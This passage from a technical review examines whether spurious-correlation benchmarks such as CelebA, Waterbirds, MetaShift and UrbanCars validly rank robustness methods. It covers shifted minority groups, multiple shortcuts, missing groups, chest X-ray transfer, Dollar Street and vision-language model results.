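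K also depends on the network. Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model, for text, and they warn that K cannot be compared between the two. The study has only two text benchmarks, so MultiNLI's slope must depend largely on comparisons with image benchmarks, which makes the rejection of MultiNLI less secure. The K values for CelebA and MetaShift are comparable because they come from the same kind of network, but the two might rank differently with a newer one.

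All three measures, as Bell and colleagues apply them, need group labels. When the researchers randomly changed more of the attribute annotations in Waterbirds, K became less able to detect the correlation. Wrong indoor and outdoor tags could therefore have lowered MetaShift's K, but nobody can say by how much without an error rate for the tags.

Agreement between benchmarks is evidence of validity only if most of them are valid. Benchmarks that share a flaw could agree closely, and a better benchmark that disagreed with them would fail a test based on agreement.

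The conclusion about MetaShift applies only to the indoor/outdoor task. *SAGE* trains on 348 cats on beds, 202 cats on sofas, 124 dogs on benches and 350 dogs on bikes. In this version, as in *Discover and Cure*'s, no training group breaks the correlation, so reweighting the groups leaves it intact. K would then compare two networks that can both use the shortcut, so it could be close to zero even if the shortcut did great harm.

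### Later studies of validity

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) tests benchmarks by comparing networks' accuracy on familiar and shifted data, rather than by comparing the benchmarks' rankings. If a shift penalises spurious features, networks that gain accuracy on familiar data by using those features should lose accuracy on the shifted data. In many benchmarks, the two accuracies rise together instead, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues derived conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and showed that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still had the pattern, so they judged those datasets unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious correlations.

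Their audit concerns domain generalisation, but the idea applies loosely to the groups in CelebA and MetaShift. Yang and colleagues' comparison of stopping rules showed that average accuracy is a fairly good guide to worst-group accuracy on MetaShift but a poor one on CelebA. This agrees with Bell and colleagues' finding that spurious correlation matters much more in CelebA than in MetaShift, although the rarity of blond men in CelebA also contributes to the difference.

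An overall pattern can also hide failures on some of the images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched benchmarks for subsets on which networks with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. In one set of camera-trap photographs, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the test images was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images. The search looks for such reversals, so finding one is not surprising, but the selected images also differed recognisably from the rest. They included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out resembled the training images, such as bobcats centred in daylight. A low K for MetaShift as a whole therefore does not rule out a strong shortcut in some of its photographs.

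Some papers object that the older benchmarks have become too easy or too narrow. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a computer-generated image dataset, notes that Waterbirds and CelebA contain spurious correlations but no unseen test domains. The abstract of a later version also lists over-saturation among the faults of earlier datasets. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* suggests that some methods' high scores on Waterbirds may reflect overfitting to the benchmark. The small gaps between the best methods on CelebA are consistent with saturation, though they could also come from label errors and the small number of blond men.

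*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers an explanation for why the benchmarks disagree. It argues that methods using group information do well where the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between training and test, as in CelebA and Waterbirds. Subtler shifts involving many features at once, as in the DomainBed collection, weaken the conditions these methods need. If so, a method's rank would depend on both the kind of shift and its severity, and a single number such as K cannot represent both.

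In the paper's experiment with coloured digits, the amount of training data also affected how clearly the task separated methods. With 500 training images, ERM scored 69.0%, IRM 72.0% and a network that had no access to colour 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0%, 91.0% and 93.0%, so the gap between ERM and the network without colour shrank from 13 points to 3.

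## What the benchmarks say about real distribution shift

Even if a benchmark ranks methods consistently, the ranking applies only to the kind of shift that the benchmark tests. Worst-group accuracy covers every mixture of the same groups. Anyone who uses it to predict accuracy in practice has to assume three more things:

- The images within each group do not change.
- Researchers know which attribute misleads the classifier, have labels for it, and need to consider only that one.
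- Every group occurs in the training data.

Some papers interpret worst-group accuracy more broadly. Another paper called *SAGE* (2025), which searches for better text prompts for vision-language models, treats it as a sign of overall robustness to spurious correlations under distribution shift. Experiments that drop the assumptions one at a time show how far that interpretation holds.

### When the images within a group change

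*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) changes only the minority group between training and test. In its version of CelebA, the blond men in the training set have no glasses, and those in the test set all wear them. In its version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl such as mallards in the training set and seabirds such as puffins in the test set.

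The table compares worst-group accuracy on the usual and the shifted data. PDE starts training on a small balanced subset and gradually adds the rest. DFR rebalances the training data here, not the validation data.

| Method | CelebA, usual | CelebA, shifted | Waterbirds, usual | Waterbirds, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% | 89.2% | 79.1% |
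| DFR | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% | 90.3% | 84.4% |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% | 93.7% |

On CelebA, the four existing methods lost between 29 and 35 points, while Group DRO's average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%. The drops are approximate because some of the usual scores come from the methods' original papers. The shifted test group is also probably small, since few of CelebA's blond men wear glasses. Neither problem is likely to explain a loss of 30 points.

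The Waterbirds columns are harder to compare because the original dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, and Jo and colleagues corrected this in the shifted version. Group DRO scored 94.1% on the usual version with the same correction, so the shift lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points instead of raising it by 1.1.

The two shifts also differ in kind. Seabirds on water remained in the Waterbirds training set, so the networks had seen seabirds with the correct label. In CelebA, Jo and colleagues removed glasses only from the blond men, so every man with glasses in the training set was non-blond. A network could learn to treat glasses as a sign that a man is not blond. The drop on CelebA may therefore come from a new spurious correlation as well as from unfamiliar faces. Jo and colleagues' heatmaps fit this explanation, because in the printed examples group DRO's network focuses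 on the face or the glasses instead of the hair. They chose those examples from images that group DRO got wrong and their own method got right, so the heatmaps do not measure how common the problem is.

Their method lost 18 points on CelebA, the smallest drop of the five. Group DRO prepares for any change in the groups' shares $\beta_g$. Jo and colleagues also let each group's distribution move from $P_g$ to a nearby $Q_g$:

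$$\mathcal{Q} = \Bigl\{\sum_g \beta_g Q_g \;:\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g\Bigr\}, \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

The condition on $W_\infty$, a form of the Wasserstein distance, means $P_g$ can turn into $Q_g$ without any image moving farther than $\epsilon_g$. Jo and colleagues measure this movement in the features the network computes just before its last layer, where a small step can correspond to a change in content. The limit $\epsilon_g$ is wider for small groups because a few images represent a group less reliably. For CelebA's blond men, it is about seven times the limit for non-blond women.

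Training then minimises an upper bound on the worst expected loss over this set:

$$\min_\theta \max_\beta \sum_g \beta_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert z' - z(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_g} \ell(\theta; z', y)\Bigr]$$

Here $z(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$. The algorithm adds one step to group DRO. Before it uses the loss on an image, it shifts the image's features by at most $\epsilon_g$ in the direction that raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0$, the algorithm is the same as group DRO.

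Jo and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ without looking at the shifted test data. They sorted each group's training images by the similarity of their features and held out the 20% at one end or the other to simulate a change within the group. The other methods have no $\epsilon$ to tune this way, so some of the 11-point lead over LISA could come from the tuning procedure. The groups still matter. When they ignored the groups and let all images move by the same distance, worst-group accuracy was much lower at every distance they tried.

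### More than one shortcut

If CelebA's groups had also been split by glasses, blond men with glasses would have been a separate group with no training images. Whether a change happens within groups or between them depends on which attributes the researchers recorded.

A benchmark's groups cannot cover every attribute, because the number of groups is the number of classes multiplied by the number of values of each attribute (*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, 2026). In CelebA, the hair-colour task has four groups when gender is the only attribute, and adding glasses would make eight. Using all 39 annotations other than blond hair would make $2^{40}$ groups, about a trillion, but the dataset has only 202,599 photographs.

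Which attribute counts as spurious is also partly a convention. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) uses CelebA with smiling as the label and blond hair as the spurious attribute, although blond hair is the label in the usual task. One recorded attribute may stand for many visible cues. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) notes that a researcher can cut a bird out of its background but cannot separate gender from hairstyle as cleanly, because the two are linked in real faces.

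A method that suppresses one cue may make a network rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to test this. Each picture shows a car in the middle, a background, and a second object on the right. The classifier must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background and 95% have an urban object such as a fire hydrant, and the same holds for country cars with country backgrounds and objects such as cows. The two cues are independent within each class:

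| Background | Object | Share of each class |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 90.25% |
| Unusual | Usual | 4.75% |
| Usual | Unusual | 4.75% |
| Unusual | Unusual | 0.25% |

With 4,000 training images per class, the last row amounts to ten images of urban cars and ten of country cars.

Li and colleagues argue that worst-group accuracy is a poor measure here because it reflects only the cars for which both cues are unusual. In a hypothetical example, a method raises accuracy from 60% to 80% on cars with an unusual background, lowers it from 80% to 60% on cars with an unusual object, and leaves it at 40% when both are unusual. Worst-group accuracy stays at 40%, even though the network now relies less on the background and more on the object. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps, each the difference between accuracy on the training mix and accuracy on cars with an unusual background,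 an unusual object, or both.

In experiments on UrbanCars, many methods, including some designed to remove shortcuts, reduced reliance on one cue but increased it on another. This is direct evidence against treating a gain on a single labelled attribute as general robustness. But UrbanCars is an artificial dataset with two equally strong cues, so the effect could differ considerably in size in ordinary photographs.

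Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that no one had added deliberately. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learned to associate the watermark with cartons. When the researchers added a watermark to every validation image, the overall accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

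Whether suppressing texture strengthened the watermark shortcut depends on the measure. Training a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, a standard way to reduce reliance on texture, increased the watermark's accuracy gain on cartons to 52 points. But the overall accuracy drop caused by the watermark shrank from 26.7 to 17.3 points, and was also smaller as a share of each network's original accuracy.

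Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, alters the images to target each known type of shortcut. It needs no labels for individual images, but someone still has to know which shortcuts to look for. Li and colleagues add that no method can remove shortcuts without assuming something about which features are the wrong ones.

### Groups that are missing or simply rare

Robustness methods also help more with some types of shift than with others. Yang and colleagues distinguish four types: spurious correlation, class imbalance, attribute imbalance, in which some attribute values are rare regardless of class, and attribute generalisation, in which some values do not occur in training.

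Their experiment on balancing the data for one part of the network at a time covered all four. Each number is the relative change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM.

| Type of shift | Balanced earlier layers | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3% | +8.1% |
| Class imbalance | −0.2% | +11.9% |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1% | 0.0% |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4% | −0.4% |

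Balancing the last layer can help only if ERM has already learned useful features. If an attribute value is rare, the features may be poor, which would explain the small gain from balancing the earlier layers. If the value never occurs, there are no examples to balance.

The scores on individual datasets mostly agree. The next table gives worst-group accuracy when researchers don't know the attributes. The best of 16 other methods will tend to beat ERM by chance alone, so a small gain is weak evidence that a method is better.

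| Dataset | Types of shift | ERM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 74.1% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 50.1% | 61.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 68.7% |
| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalisation | 76.8% | 78.2% |
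| Living17 | Attribute generalisation | 27.7% | 33.1% |

Living17, one of the BREEDS datasets, tests classifiers on kinds of animal that were not in the training data. Yang and colleagues conclude that there has been no progress on attribute generalisation, which looks slightly too strong given the gain of 5.4 points on Living17. Class balancing is unlikely to have caused that gain, because three methods that reweight the classes scored exactly the same as ERM, as expected if the classes were already equal in size.

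NICO++ also has missing groups, but its scores are too coarse to settle the question. Several methods scored 25.0% or 33.3% with no variation between runs, and others scored 30.6%, which is the mean of two runs at 33.3% and one at 25.0%. These scores are consistent with a worst group of 12 test images, where each image changes accuracy by 8.3 percentage points.

Some researchers deliberately remove the counterexamples from the training data. *Invariance Pair Guidance* uses Waterbirds-100, in which every training bird has its usual background but the test set contains all four groups. The paper then supplies the missing information through pairs of pictures that show the same bird on two backgrounds. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) treats waterbirds on land as a separate target domain. MetaShift's shelf tests also use a context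 that does not occur in training. These tests more closely resemble deploying a classifier in a new place, but a good score on the usual four-group task is weak evidence of how well a classifier will do on them.

### From faces to chest X-rays

The chest X-rays in CheXpert provide a rough check on whether gains on CelebA carry over to data from a practical field. Across the 17 methods in Yang and colleagues' results without attributes, the correlation between worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on CheXpert is 0.80 (95% interval about 0.5 to 0.9), much higher than the 0.30 between CelebA and Waterbirds. The correlation between MetaShift and CheXpert is 0.70, or 0.48 without the outlier LfF.

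The correction for unequal classes is probably most of what carries over from CelebA to CheXpert. Every method that scored above 68% on CheXpert, including group DRO with the classes as its groups, compensates in some way for the rarer class. ERM and several methods without such a correction scored about 50% or less. A user whose data has a rare class can therefore learn something from CelebA, but more about class imbalance than about gender or any other shortcut.

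On MIMIC-CXR, by contrast, only one method beat ERM, and by just 0.1 points. Class resampling, the best method on CelebA, scored 1.1 points below ERM. All three tasks use images from medical practice, but none of these scores comes from a classifier used in a clinic.

### Dollar Street and the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues tried to turn benchmark results into advice for a new dataset. They compared three ways of choosing a training method:

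1. Take the method with the best average over all the benchmarks, which was group DRO.
2. Take the method with the best average over the benchmarks they consider valid, which was resampling.
3. Find the benchmark with the closest value of K, their measure of difficulty due to spurious correlation, and take the method that does best on it.

They applied these rules to Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. The task is to classify 42 kinds of object, and the groups are geographic regions. Earlier studies had found that image classifiers do worse on photographs from non-Western regions, so this is a real failure that existed before anyone designed a benchmark for it.

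| Rule | Method | Worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all benchmarks | Group DRO | 58.65% |
| Average over valid benchmarks | Resampling | 58.81% |
| Nearest benchmark (NICO++) | Focal loss | 59.25% |

The order matches Bell and colleagues' prediction, but only 0.60 points separate the best from the worst. Even if two methods disagreed on just 10% of the images, distinguishing a gap of this size from chance would take about 10,700 test images from the worst region. The result does not show that choosing the nearest benchmark helps.

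Their other datasets give mixed support. The nearest-benchmark rule picked the best of the three methods, or tied for the best, on five of eight datasets. For MetaShift, however, the nearest benchmark was a task with coloured digits, and the rule picked LISA, which scored 72.3%, below both group DRO (75.9%) and resampling (80.0%). Averaged over the eight datasets, the rule did 0.3 points better than always using group DRO and 0.5 points worse than always using resampling, a deficit due entirely to MetaShift.

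The result for CelebA is more encouraging. Its nearest benchmark was CheXpert, an X-ray benchmark on which the best method was a loss that gives more weight to rare classes. That method scored 87.4% on CelebA, compared with 87.2% for group DRO. As in Yang and colleagues' results, class imbalance seems to link the two benchmarks.

Dollar Street also has a low K, so reweighting the regions does little to improve predictions for the worst one. Bell and colleagues conclude that spurious correlation is probably not the main reason for the lower accuracy there. For example, objects with the same name can look different across regions, and a stove unlike anything in the training set is hard to recognise whether or not the classifier relies on the kitchen around it. If they are right, a method could perform very well on CelebA and do almost nothing for people whose homes the training data barely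 cover.

### What a controlled test can establish

A benchmark can be useful without resembling every real shift. Li and colleagues call the single-shortcut setting a useful simplification, even though they criticise the field for relying on it. If backgrounds, lighting, cameras and objects all changed at once, a drop in accuracy would have no clear cause. Waterbirds changes only the background, so a large drop on waterbirds over land suggests that the background is the cause. CelebA is less controlled, but it still shows one group on which ERM fails badly.

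This is a good defence of the benchmarks as diagnostic tests. A low score on blond men is a warning because the classifier has failed under favourable conditions, with a known attribute and familiar kinds of image. A high score shows that the method can correct a known imbalance when the groups stay the same, but not that it still works when the images within a group change, as they did in Jo and colleagues' experiment.

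### Vision-language models

Vision-language models are trained on images together with text, and users can put questions to them directly. They never learn from CelebA's 162,770 training images as a classifier does, so they need not pick up its low prior odds for blond men. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, asked one such model, Qwen2-VL, whether the person in each CelebA image had blond hair. Its accuracy was:

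| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| Blond | 98.3% | 96.6% |

The model recognised nearly all the blond men, the group on which ERM does worst. Hosseini and colleagues argue that CelebA is therefore no longer a meaningful test of spurious correlation for such models. But the model does worst on non-blond women, the largest group, and its worst-group accuracy of 74.8% is well below group DRO's 88.9%.

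If the groups had the same sizes as in the official test set, Qwen2-VL's average accuracy would be about 80.5%, below the 87% that a program would get by always answering "non-blond". Only about 11% of the men it called blond would be labeled blond. Qwen2-VL therefore appears to answer "blond" on weaker evidence than CelebA's annotators did, for both men and women, which inflates its accuracy on blond people.

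Hosseini and colleagues point to noisy labels, and print examples in which hair colour is hard even for a person to judge. All of these examples show people labelled blond whom the model classified as non-blond. With the test set's proportions, there would be about 50 such disagreements, and about 3,840 in which the model classified people labelled non-blond as blond. The annotators and the model evidently separate blond from non-blond at different points, but the printed examples cannot show which label is correct in most cases.

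The same paper tested three models on Waterbirds after giving them a list of the species that count as waterbirds.

| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

All three did worse when the background was unusual. So a model can do well on CelebA's blond men and still make errors because of the background. Hosseini and colleagues caution that the pasted pictures look unnatural, which could cause some of the errors.

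Their results on ordinary photographs avoid that problem. For each kind of object, a language model suggested up to 32 things that often appear with it, and an object detector ranked the photographs by how clearly each cue was present. Each vision-language model had to classify the object as present or absent. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 88.0% in photographs with the most influential cue and 67.6% in photographs without it. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes, but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse.

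Choosing the cue with the largest gap makes the average gap larger than it would be for a typical cue. However, Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline, and people who checked the detector's output on COCO agreed with it 93% of the time. An effect also appeared in a simpler comparison that does not search for the largest gap. Qwen2-VL reported an absent object in 9.5% of images that contained a misleading cue for it, and in 1.1% of randomly chosen images.

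This is the closest evidence on how CelebA relates to the kind of problem in MetaShift, because COCO also supplied the photographs for one of Liang and Zou's cat and dog tests. It does not include a worst-group accuracy on MetaShift itself. *$A^2$*'s results with DINOv2 show only that a larger pretrained network did better when the indoor and outdoor contexts were reversed.

The models in these tables date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Any large model's scores may also be affected by contamination, meaning that the test images were in its training data. CelebA's photographs came from the internet, and both they and Visual Genome's have been public for years, so some overlap is likely. The extent of the overlap for Qwen2-VL is unknown.

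The model's errors suggest that it had not simply memorised CelebA's hair labels, because its predictions differed from them for a quarter of the non-blond women. It could still have been trained on the same photographs with captions that named the celebrities. Contamination could matter more for MetaShift's cats and dogs, since an ordinary caption often names the animal. New photographs sorted into the same groups would be a cleaner test.

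Large training sets can also contain shortcuts, because collecting more images from the web does not remove a correlation that is common there. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons when Li and colleagues added their watermark to the images. They found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP.

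### What newer benchmarks relax

Several later benchmarks drop one or more of the assumptions behind the four-group tests.

| Benchmark | Assumption it drops | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted CelebA and Waterbirds | Images within the minority group stay the same | One known, labelled attribute defines the groups |
| UrbanCars | There is only one shortcut | Both shortcuts are known, and every group occurs in training |
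| SpuCo | There is only one shortcut | The groups are known in advance |
| Spawrious | There is only one shortcut, and the test has no new domains | The groups are known in advance |
| Waterbirds-100 | Every group occurs in training | One known attribute defines the groups |
| ImageNet-W, the watermark test | Researchers build the shortcut into the data or choose it from existing labels | The test varies one cue |
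| SpuriVerse | One narrow task has a few known shortcuts | People can identify the cue that causes an error |

*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a SpuCo task with natural photographs in which big dogs are mostly outdoors and small dogs mostly indoors. The task resembles MetaShift's indoor/outdoor test, but the label is the dog's size.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) argues that datasets such as Spawrious, SpuCo and UrbanCars still contain few tasks and few correlations. Its benchmark, SpuriVerse, collects 124 spurious correlations from real-world data, and the best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. That figure doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary photographs, because the benchmark consists of cases that involve a misleading cue. SpuriVerse tests finished models and can reveal that they rely on shortcuts,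 but comparing group DRO with resampling still requires a training set with recorded groups, such as CelebA.
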